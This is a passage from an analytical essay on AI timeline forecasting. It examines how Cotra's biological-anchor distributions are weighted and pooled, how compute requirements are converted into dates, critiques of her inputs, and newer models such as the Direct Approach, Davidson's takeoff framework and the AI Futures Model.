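Before mixing the distributions, Cotra applied her discount for training runs that companies could already afford. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, the discount shrinks steadily as the exponent rises, so about half of the original density remains at 10^25. The upper limit makes sense because, at her optimistic price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion in 2020, and no company had tried anything like that.

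The cut changes the weights as well as the shapes of the distributions. If a hypothesis gave a 30% probability to amounts that the evidence has since ruled out, it gave only a 70% probability to what people have actually observed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then lowers its weight:

new weight = old weight × share that survives ÷ weighted average share that survives

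The lifetime distribution loses 30% of its probability, the short-horizon one loses about 10%, and each of the others loses less than 5%. Cotra's charts don't show these losses because her plotting software rescales every curve to have the same area. A curve that has lost its lower end becomes narrower and taller, so she has to account for the loss in the weights.

She did this by judgement and gives only the final weights. If we run the formula backwards and assume the other hypotheses were unaffected, the lifetime anchor would have started at about 7% and the short horizon at about 21%. Elsewhere she describes the evidence against the lifetime anchor as almost a factor of two, which is a larger cut than this 30% loss but would still put its starting weight at only about 9%. So her doubts about the lifetime anchor come mostly from how much data models need, and the cut plays a minor part.

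### Where the middle falls

A simple way to find the median of the mixture is to treat each hypothesis as if all its probability were at its own median, then add up the weights from the lowest median to the highest. The total is 35% after the genome anchor and 65% after the medium-horizon anchor, so it passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor's median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The weights happen to balance, with 35% below the medium horizon and 35% above it. The weighted average of the six anchors' exponents is 34.5, the same as the exponent of the medium-horizon median. This explains why, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes, the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and keeping only the medium horizon would barely change the model's estimates. Alexander wasn't sure whether this was the method working as intended or good luck.

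Removing the extremes has little effect on the middle for the same reason. Without the lifetime anchor, the evolution anchor and the allowance for larger amounts, the other four weights rescale to 27%, 13%, 40% and 20%. The total still passes 50% inside the medium horizon. But the tails change a great deal:

| With each anchor at its own median | All seven weights | Extremes removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
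| Median | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
| Chance that 10^28 FLOP is enough | 5% | 0% |
| Chance that more than 10^38 FLOP is necessary | 20% | 0% |

Cotra assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if it needs more computation than the evolution anchor predicts, so the 10% she reserves for that possibility adds directly to her probability of no transformative AI by 2100. The small weights at either end therefore matter to someone who mainly wants to know whether it could come very soon, or not for a century. For the median, it is more useful to question the numbers inside the medium-horizon anchor.

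Large changes to the weights can move the median, and further up than down. Moving 20 percentage points from the hypotheses above the medium horizon to the short horizon would lower the median by a factor of ten, to the genome anchor's 3 × 10^33. Moving 20 points from the lower-compute hypotheses to the long horizon would raise it by a factor of more than 3,000, to 10^38. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) shifted toward the lower-compute hypotheses. Short-horizon training had come to look more promising, which was one of her reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner.

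Putting each anchor at a single point exaggerates these jumps. The real distributions cover many orders of magnitude and overlap, so the median of the real mixture would move gradually. The shortcut also misplaces some of the probability. For example, it gives a 25% chance that 10^31 FLOP is enough because it counts the short horizon's whole weight, even though half of that distribution lies above its median.

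### Roodman's objection

David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, thought it was wrong to average the distributions. The hypotheses contradict one another, but in principle they all measure how much computation a transformative model needs. The usual Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions at each point, then rescale so that the total probability is 1. He argued that averaging them discards the information that they must agree.

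The difference can be very large. For example, two equally weighted normal curves might be centred on 10^28 FLOP, like the lifetime anchor, and 10^41 FLOP, like the evolution anchor. If each has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, about two thirds of its probability lies within that distance of its centre.

The variance of a mixture, which is the square of its standard deviation, has two parts. As Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, set out, it is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Both centres are 6.5 from the midpoint, so

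variance when averaging = 3² + 6.5² = 51.25, a standard deviation of about 7.2

When normal curves are multiplied, their *precisions* add up. A precision is 1 divided by the variance:

precision when multiplying = 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9, a variance of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.1

| | Averaging | Multiplying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Two humps, at 10^28 and 10^41 | One hump, at 10^34.5 |
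| Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| Chance that 10^28 FLOP is enough | 25% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the requirement is between 10^33 and 10^36 | 4% | 52% |

Both methods give a median of 10^34.5, but their distributions differ in nearly every other way. Multiplying puts the peak at an amount that is unlikely on either hypothesis, because 10^28 is extremely unlikely under the evolution curve and 10^41 is under the lifetime curve. Roodman acknowledged that this looks odd and explained the midpoint as the least unlikely value given both pieces of evidence.

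He mainly wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and perhaps to settle on one, rather than to make a mechanical change to the formula. He suggested two levels of training. On the inner level, a single network learns, much as an animal does while growing up. On the outer level, researchers search for better designs, much as evolution did, and every step of that search requires a complete run of the inner level.

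### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements?

Readers of Roodman's review replied that the anchors are competing hypotheses about what the cheapest transformative model will require, rather than measurements, so at most one can be right. For example, the effective horizon can't be both a few seconds and several years. One reader pointed out that Cotra could have scaled down the evolution anchor because human designers are likely to be better than natural selection. She left it high as a soft upper limit, which she would not have done if she had meant it as her best estimate of the requirement.

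Suppose a parcel is coming either by air, which takes about three days, or by sea, which takes about forty, and you don't know which. It makes sense to average the two distributions, and not to expect the parcel on day 21. If two surveyors have independently measured the height of a mountain, however, the truth probably lies between their figures, and two measurements should leave you more certain than one.

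The reply is right about most of Cotra's mixture. The two curves above are themselves a good argument for it. If they really were independent measurements of one quantity, with errors of the stated size, they would differ by 13 orders of magnitude or more only about 0.2% of the time. Somebody who saw such a gap should suspect that one of the measurements was wrong, not settle on the midpoint with extra confidence. (With a standard deviation of five, which is closer to the extra uncertainty that Cotra built into these two anchors, the figure is about 7%.)

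Multiplying would also count some evidence several times, because nearly all the anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is a hundred times too low, several anchors will be too low as well, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

Roodman still has a point about the genome anchor. If the genome only indicates how much of a network's training data needs a long horizon, it is evidence about which of the neural network hypotheses has the right horizon, not an alternative to them. It would be more consistent to use it to adjust the weights on the three horizons than to give it a weight of its own. The effect would probably be small, because the genome anchor's median is only a factor of ten below that of the medium horizon.

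In his two-level model, the lifetime anchor roughly describes the inner level and the evolution anchor the outer one. The gap between them therefore partly reflects how much of evolution's search researchers would have to repeat, a connection the mixture doesn't show. Nobody knows how much they would have to repeat, so a single framework would turn the disagreement between anchors into uncertainty about that input. A forecaster who fully accounted for this uncertainty might end up with a distribution nearly as wide as Cotra's.

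Another reader suggested that, because any one of several routes to transformative AI would be enough, the requirement should be the minimum amount of compute among the routes that work. Cotra's weights already allow for this, because each is the probability that a hypothesis describes the smallest sufficient training run. Taking a minimum as well would count the advantage of having several routes twice.

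### Rules from the statistical literature

Statisticians have studied for decades how to combine distributions, a problem usually called *opinion pooling*. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, surveyed the field and found no rule that everyone accepts or that works best in every case. Cotra's mixture is, in their terms, a *linear pool*.

Her mixture also has the form of *Bayesian model averaging*. A statistician who isn't sure which of several models is true computes a distribution from each and averages them, weighting each by the probability that its model is true. Koliander and colleagues show that this is the same calculation as a linear pool. If the weights are the right probabilities and each distribution is right given its hypothesis, the average follows from the rules of probability. Statisticians usually calculate the weights from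 how well each model fits a set of data, but Cotra had almost no such data. Apart from the evidence behind her cut, her weights come from argument and judgement.

Multiplication is right in a different situation. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives the example of independent data that all estimate the same average. Koliander and colleagues give the exact rule for forecasters who share a starting distribution, or *prior*, and then each see separate evidence. For two of them it is

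p(x) ∝ p₁(x) × p₂(x) ÷ p₀(x)

where p₀ is the shared prior and ∝ means "proportional to". The division is there because both forecasters have already included the prior, and it should count only once. The evidence also has to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Two people who have read the same report don't meet that condition. If both say 10^34 FLOP with a standard deviation of three, plain multiplication shrinks it to 2.1 although neither has learned anything from the other.

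#### Logarithmic pooling

Between these two rules lies the *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies the distributions after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(x) ∝ p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × …

The weights again sum to 1, so this is a geometric average of the densities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it as averaging the experts' evidence, whereas multiplication adds the evidence up. Combining identical forecasts therefore leaves them unchanged. For the two curves centred on 10^28 and 10^41, the geometric average has a single hump at 10^34.5 with a standard deviation of three, and gives a 1.5% chance that 10^28 FLOP is enough.

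The logarithmic pool gives much more influence than ordinary averaging does to forecasters who think something is very unlikely. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by some date at 50% and another puts it at 0.1%. Their ordinary average is about 25%, and it would barely change if the second forecaster had said 1%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, but would give about 9% if the second forecaster had said 1%. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this extra influence may be why the logarithmic pool typically does better than ordinary averaging on real data.

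This sensitivity can also do harm. Koliander and colleagues explain that, when several sensors are combined to track moving objects, logarithmic pooling suffers more when one sensor misses a real object, because that sensor's low probability can nearly cancel what the others have detected, while linear pooling suffers more from false alarms. Letting one hypothesis cancel the others in this way makes no sense when any of them might be true. The long-horizon hypothesis gives almost no probability to very small training runs, but they shouldn't be ruled out, because the short-horizon hypothesis might be right.

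*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. It proves that an equally weighted linear or logarithmic pool always scores at least as well as its members do on average. Plain multiplication has no such guarantee, because multiplying two identical forecasts can produce a narrower one that gives a surprising outcome less density than either did. The theorem doesn't show which of the two pools to choose, and a pool can still score worse than its best member.

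The pools also respond differently to new evidence. Koliander and colleagues explain that a logarithmic pool gives the same result whether everyone updates on a shared piece of evidence before the pooling or the pool is updated afterwards. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property, so Cotra had to reconsider her weights after the cut. If she had trimmed and rescaled each distribution but kept the old weights, the lifetime anchor would have lost no weight for having assigned probability to small training runs being enough.

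#### Too wide or too narrow?

Howerton and colleagues report that averaging well-calibrated distributions in a linear pool gives a well-calibrated result only if the distributions are all identical. Otherwise the result is too wide. (A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for instance, things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* rejected Bayesian model averaging partly because its individual models were already well calibrated and averaging them spread the forecast too widely.

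They averaged quantiles instead, taking the mean of the models' medians, the mean of their 10th percentiles and so on. For the two curves in the example, this happens to give the same answer as the logarithmic pool. A linear pool is wider, however, which can be an improvement if the individual forecasts are overconfident.

This doesn't show that Cotra's mixture is too wide. Each weather model gave a complete forecast of the same temperature or wind speed, whereas each of her anchors estimates the requirement only on the assumption that a particular hypothesis is true. The differences between the anchors are a large part of her uncertainty, and quantile averaging would remove them as if they were random errors.

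Weather forecasters can test a rule for combining predictions against thousands of past days, but nobody can do that for transformative AI. Howerton and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with projections of epidemics under policies that governments might never adopt. They recommend choosing a rule according to why the predictions differ. The combined forecast should keep the differences if the predictions represent different possible futures, and average them away if they are noisy versions of the same forecast.

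The same forecast can need both methods. Suppose ten people study Cotra's report and each builds a mixture with different weights. Averaging over the hypotheses is right within each person's forecast. But the ten results are attempts at the same overall judgement, so there is a better case for combining them with a logarithmic pool or by averaging quantiles. The AI Futures Project's 2026 mixture, which the section on newer models covers, is harder to classify because its three methods all estimate when the same milestone will arrive.

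## How does a compute requirement become a date?

Cotra's mixture gives the probability that a training run of a certain size would be enough to produce transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. To turn this into a date, she forecasts three trends from 2025 to 2100. Better algorithms reduce the computation that training needs, cheaper chips let each dollar buy more of it, and developers become willing to spend more on a single run. She starts in 2025 because, as Epoch AI explains, she expected the computation used in the largest runs to grow very fast until then and more slowly afterwards.

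### The basic arithmetic

The three trends multiply together, so on a logarithmic scale they add up. Something that doubles every T years grows by 0.301 ÷ T orders of magnitude a year, because 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. With round figures close to Cotra's:

| Trend | Rate | Orders of magnitude a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | Requirement halves every 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Prices | Cost of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years | 0.12 |
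| Spending | Largest budget doubles every 2 years | 0.15 |
| All three | | 0.39 |

Adding 0.39 orders of magnitude a year means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. If transformative AI needed ten orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could afford, closing the gap at that rate would take about 26 years (10 ÷ 0.39).

The gap in Cotra's model is smaller than that. She assumed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so the run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The median for the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, is 7.9 orders of magnitude higher, so at this pace somebody could afford it in 2045. Her model's median is later, 2052, partly because she assumes that every trend slows before 2100.

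### Better algorithms

Cotra's main evidence on algorithms was a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* summarises. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet set a new standard for recognising what was in photographs. Hernandez and Brown took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP this took. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would have cut costs by a factor of 11 over the same period.

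Other evidence pointed to similar rates. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017, and Paul Christiano read an older survey of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with halving times of 24 to 42 months. Researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark, but they can't measure progress on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra as admitting that there is "massive room for judgment" in how much to slow the rate, and that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

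She also gave each hypothesis its own rate and limit of improvement. If the lifetime anchor is right, training already takes little compute, so there is much less left to improve than if the evolution anchor is right.

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Greatest total improvement | Median affordable in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2037 |
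| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2062 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2077 |

The years in the last column come from a simplified calculation, not from Cotra. The calculation starts all three trends in 2025 and runs each at its full rate until that trend reaches its limit. The limits on prices and spending are described below.

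### Cheaper computation

Cotra assumed that the price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years. It had halved every one or two years under Moore's law until the mid-2000s, but only every three or four between 2008 and 2018. She thought the slower trend was more informative about the near future, but she didn't want to project a single slow decade over the next several, because the faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a big improvement on its predecessor.

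She expected designing chips for AI to bring a one-time gain of about sixfold. Moving less data within the machine could cut costs by a factor of three, and doing the arithmetic with fewer digits could halve them again. In the long run she hoped for more exotic technology, such as computing with light. She capped the total at 10^24 FLOP per dollar, about a million times the 2025 level, and prices would reach that cap in the late 2070s.

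Cotra considered this the forecast in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the semiconductor industry's projections. In 2022 she raised the starting value for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times the original. The A100 offered two to three times more FLOP per dollar than the chip she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of their chips' theoretical speed instead of a third. At a growth rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold increase in FLOP per dollar takes about two and a half years.

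### Bigger budgets

A $1 billion run in 2025 would require spending to double about every six months from 2020, which matched Cotra's understanding of the recent trend. Epoch AI later found that an influential OpenAI analysis had overestimated how fast training runs were growing, and that the trend may already have been breaking down when OpenAI published the analysis.

For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company could raise. The largest technology firms had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion each. A firm that could borrow 10% to 50% of its value might put hundreds of billions of dollars into building a transformative model by 2040. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the project's total cost to between two and ten times that of the final training run, so she allowed $100 billion for the run. Spending that grows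 from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles about every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years, while Hadshar lists 2.5 as the model's input.

The limit is 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra based it on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If GDP grows by 3% a year, as Cotra assumes, a budget that doubles every two years reaches the limit in about 2042. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which adds 0.013 orders of magnitude a year.

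### Reading off the curve

For each year, the model works out the largest affordable run and looks up how likely it is to be enough:

P(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(S(t) × D(t) × Gᵢ(t))

S(t) is the largest budget in year t, D(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and Gᵢ(t) is how many times better algorithms have become if hypothesis i is right. Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution for that hypothesis, which gives the probability that a given amount of computation would be enough with 2020 algorithms. The wᵢ are Cotra's weights.

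In the simplified calculation, the largest budget in 2044 is about $460 billion and a dollar buys about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so the largest training run uses nearly 4 × 10^31 FLOP. The medium-horizon hypothesis assumes algorithms are about 750 times better than in 2020, which makes the run equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 terms. This matches the hypothesis's median requirement, so half of its 30% weight counts towards the total. The genome anchor has also reached its median and contributes half of its 10% weight. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors contribute most of their weight, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors contribute very little. The total probability is a bit over 40%.

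Repeating this for every year produces the cumulative curve. Cotra's own curve reaches this level a few years later, probably because growth in her model slows gradually as it approaches the limits instead of stopping abruptly.

### The forecast of 2020

According to Epoch AI, Cotra's best-guess inputs give about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The probability rises fastest in the 2030s and 2040s, when all three trends are still strong.

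She also ran the model with more conservative and more aggressive assumptions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates:

| Probability of transformative AI | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Published accounts of the forecast differ slightly, mostly because of rounding. Hadshar gives 46% for 2050 instead of 47%. Cotra stated her overall median as 2050 to avoid seeming too precise, and Karnofsky's summary gives "about 50%" by 2055. His "better than 10%" by 2036 is a minimum, so it is consistent with 18%. The figures for the conservative version's median are harder to reconcile. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives 2090, while the forecaster Matthew Barnett put it "right at 2100". The earlier date fits better with a 60% chance by 2100.

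These are probabilities that somebody could afford the computation. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might come later than this if developers had the money and knew what to do but lacked the data or training environments. She thought the error from such omissions was probably smaller than the uncertainty already in the model. Commenting on Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo argued that the framework can accommodate this worry: someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can assign more probability to very large requirements and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data collection. The calculation still works, but a FLOP then no longer measures computation alone, and the forecaster loses some of the advantage of using a measurable quantity.

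### Single numbers for uncertain trends

Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, objected that Cotra treated too few of her inputs as uncertain. Her distribution for the 2020 requirement runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but each of the three trends is a point estimate, so the final curve leaves out any doubt about how fast prices will fall. He thought that including this doubt would widen the curve so much that the report should hardly change the mind of someone who, like him, already expected AI in "very roughly 10 to 100 years".

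A reader replied that this ought to make people take early dates more seriously, because extra uncertainty makes both very early and very late dates more likely. For example, giving Cotra's three scenarios equal weight raises the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 18% to 22% and lowers the chance by 2100 from 80% to 77%. But slower growth delays the date by more than equally faster growth brings it forward. A gap of ten orders of magnitude takes 26 years to close at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, 20 years at 0.49 and 34 years at 0.29.

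Barnett is right that the published curve is too narrow. His conclusion that it should also move later depends on a separate argument that the price forecast is too optimistic. He expected prices to keep halving every three or four years, or more slowly as chips approach physical limits, and gave a lasting return to faster progress only a 20% chance. In the simplified calculation, a halving time of 3.5 years delays the medium-horizon median from 2044 to 2050. The probability by 2100 changes little unless prices fall even more slowly, because at this rate they still reach Cotra's limit just before the end of the century.

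The same reader suggested that, for a decade or so, the price of computation might fall faster for AI than in general as chips became more specialised. Cotra had made much the same argument.

### How much depends on Moore's law?

Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's result depends on Moore's law continuing. In the simplified calculation, if compute prices had stopped falling in 2025, nobody could afford the compute that the medium-horizon median requires this century, because better algorithms and bigger budgets together supply only 6.4 of the necessary 7.9 orders of magnitude by 2100. If prices stop falling in 2040, the date moves from 2044 to 2076, because soon after 2040 only GDP is still growing.

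This is a serious weakness, because Cotra considered her price forecast plausible only until about 2040 and much less clear after that, which is when her median falls. It also affects Karnofsky's argument that the anchors are useful for setting bounds, which relies on developers being able to afford enormous training runs by the end of the century. Barnett pointed out that their ability to do so follows mainly from the assumed fall in prices, and that on Cotra's conservative assumptions developers don't get very close to affording a repeat of evolution.

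One of Barnett's readers, who works in the chip industry, pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. TSMC's Fab 18 cost $17 billion and opened in 2020. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole of world GDP by about 2080, so the growth in factory costs has to slow well before then. Another reader answered that each factory also produces far more than its predecessors, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. But higher output doesn't help once nobody can afford the next factory, and the first reader thought smaller factories would be much less efficient.

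Slower hardware progress would probably change the other trends too. Barnett agreed that nobody should slow the fall in hardware prices in the model and leave the other trends unchanged, but he doubted that algorithms would improve faster to compensate. Researchers would have a stronger motive to find better methods, but less computation to test them with.

This matters much less for early dates, because cheaper chips provide only 0.6 of the 2.1 orders of magnitude that the medium-horizon calculation gains between 2025 and 2030. Budgets and algorithms are more important for forecasts of the next ten years.

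### Other people's inputs

Marius Hobbhahn thought Cotra had underestimated how fast algorithms improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he used his own inputs and found that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, with a median of 2036. Cotra had already addressed the general point in her report, where she said the fast rates came from narrow benchmarks. That is a fair reason for caution, but it isn't enough to determine whether to slow the rate by a factor of 1.2 or 3.

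Faster algorithmic progress changes the date less than one might expect. If the compute requirement halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, a gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in 20 years instead of 26. But Cotra also limits the total improvement, and on the medium-horizon hypothesis algorithms would reach their limit, a factor of 1,000, in 13 years. The median requirement on that hypothesis then becomes affordable only about a year earlier. Removing the limit as well brings the date to 2041. Most of the difference between Cotra's median and Hobbhahn's must therefore come from Hobbhahn's other changes. He also adjusted the weights on the anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model, and told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution.

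Hadshar tested the trends with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants included 80 *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting events, and about 30 of them answered each of the relevant questions. Here are their median answers next to Cotra's inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
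| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs and Cotra's distribution for the 2020 requirement, the model gives a probability of about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, and the median moves to around 2090. Slower growth in spending makes the biggest difference. Many of the superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked what a company would pay if it thought transformative AI was within reach.

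The comparison is imperfect because the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, which leaves out the discounts that large companies get, and asked only about progress on image classification. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' algorithmic rate to 2.7 years, to match how Cotra had treated the same kind of evidence, the results hardly changed.

The superforecasters didn't believe the model's answer either. With their inputs, it gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey at the end of the tournament their median forecast was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as economic growth of more than 15% in a year. That is close to Cotra's standard of an economy that grows ten times faster, so the definition probably doesn't explain much of the gap. The superforecasters must have disagreed with Cotra about more than the three trends.

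## What anchors do newer models use, and how do they mix them?

The superforecasters' inputs changed how quickly developers could afford Cotra's requirement, but not the requirement itself. Other forecasters have replaced the requirement, starting from existing AI systems rather than brains. They look at how well these systems predict text, how many tasks they can do, or how much they speed up programmers.

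### Text that readers can't tell from a person's

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published the Direct Approach at Epoch AI. It rests on *scaling laws*, which describe how language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation. Researchers measure this improvement with the *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word). In the law fitted to the Chinchilla experiments of 2022, the loss falls towards a floor of 1.69 rather than zero, because even a perfect model couldn't predict exactly what somebody will write next. The gap between a model's loss and this floor measures how much its writing differs from human writing.

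Barnett and Besiroglu turned this into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given sentence. When the judge reads human text, each token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss. Going from even odds to 90% confidence means reaching odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so

tokens needed ≈ 2.2 ÷ excess loss

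Under the Chinchilla law, a training run of 10^25 FLOP leaves an excess loss of about 0.155. The ideal judge would identify that model after 14 tokens, or roughly ten words. Ten times as much computation cuts the excess loss by 30%, so the judge needs about 1.4 times as much text.

Real readers are much worse at this. Suppose a person needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, and the goal is a 10,000-token research paper that readers can't tell from a scientist's. The ideal judge should then need 200 tokens to tell the difference, which requires about 3 × 10^32 FLOP under the law. If people need only five times as much text as the ideal judge, the estimate rises to about 10^39 FLOP. Like the effective horizon in Cotra's formula, the skill of human readers is hard to measure and changes the result by many orders of magnitude.

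The result is meant as an upper bound. If a model can write papers that experts can't distinguish from real ones, it can presumably do much of the research, and other ways of building an AI that can do it may take less compute. But a finished paper leaves out most of the work behind it, including failed experiments, so a model could imitate the paper without being able to do the work. The extrapolation is also very long. The 200-token case requires an excess of 0.011, which is less than 1% of the estimated floor, so a tiny error in the floor would change the result a great deal.

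### AI that speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on how fast AI improves until the date transformative AI becomes affordable. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) drops that assumption. Davidson anchors on the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighted by economic value, and asks how long that share takes to rise from 20% to 100%.

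Davidson still based his estimate of the compute required largely on Cotra's work. His best guess was that, with 2022 algorithms, AI would need 10^36 FLOP to do every cognitive task and about four orders of magnitude less to do a fifth of them. Cotra's three trends together supply 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, which would close that gap in about ten years, whereas Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

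The difference comes from feedback. AI that can do some of the design work on chips and algorithms makes both improve faster, which allows more capable AI that can do more of the work. Investors also spend more once AI is visibly useful. The work AI can't yet do limits this feedback. In the simplest case, if AI does 20% of a researcher's tasks instantly, the researcher has 80% left and works 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. At 50% the researcher is twice as fast, and at 95% twenty times, so most of the speed-up comes when AI can do nearly all of the tasks.

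### The AI Futures Model and time horizons

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps Davidson's feedback loop and narrows the target to the Automated Coder. It measures AI capability by effective compute and uses the *time horizon* as the anchor that sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, measures their time horizons by giving them software tasks that it has also timed people on. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A system's 80% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the system has an 80% chance of completing it.

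The model works roughly as follows:

1. It relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, and extends the relation upwards.
2. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the model reads off the effective compute this requires.
3. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, which passes through today's level and reaches 100% at that requirement.
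4. As AI does more of the coding, software research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

Running this many times, with inputs drawn from each forecaster's ranges, gives a distribution of dates.

The forecasters disagreed about the horizon in step 2. Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work, while Lifland's was about 130 years. Lifland's figure could make sense even though the AI companies' own software projects don't last that long, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. An AI might need a very long horizon on them before a company could do without its engineers, and possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

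They also couldn't settle whether the horizon grows exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or faster. Two arguments favor faster growth. Going from one-week to two-week tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two, and an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. The model represents this with an input called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". At 1, each doubling takes as much progress as the one before, and at 0.9 it takes 10% less.

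An invented example shows how much this matters. An AI system starts with a horizon of one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and a working year has 2,000 hours:

| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | Doublings | Months if each takes 4 | Months if each is 10% shorter than the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working year | 11 | 44 | 27 |
| 3 working years | 12.6 | 50 | 29 |
| 130 working years | 18 | 72 | 34 |
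| Infinite | – | Never | 40 |

In the right-hand column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. Someone who accepts that column can therefore give a fairly precise date even if they are very unsure about the target. If the doublings are steady, the same uncertainty about the target leaves a range from less than four years to never.

The full AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, behaves in the same way. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which proposes an alternative with eight parameters, found that changing this one input could move the full model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to set the input's value, and that even rough estimates of how much AI speeds people up would probably work better.

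#### The update of April 2026

By April, the newest models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because he was impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project reported that his median forecast for the Automated Coder's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

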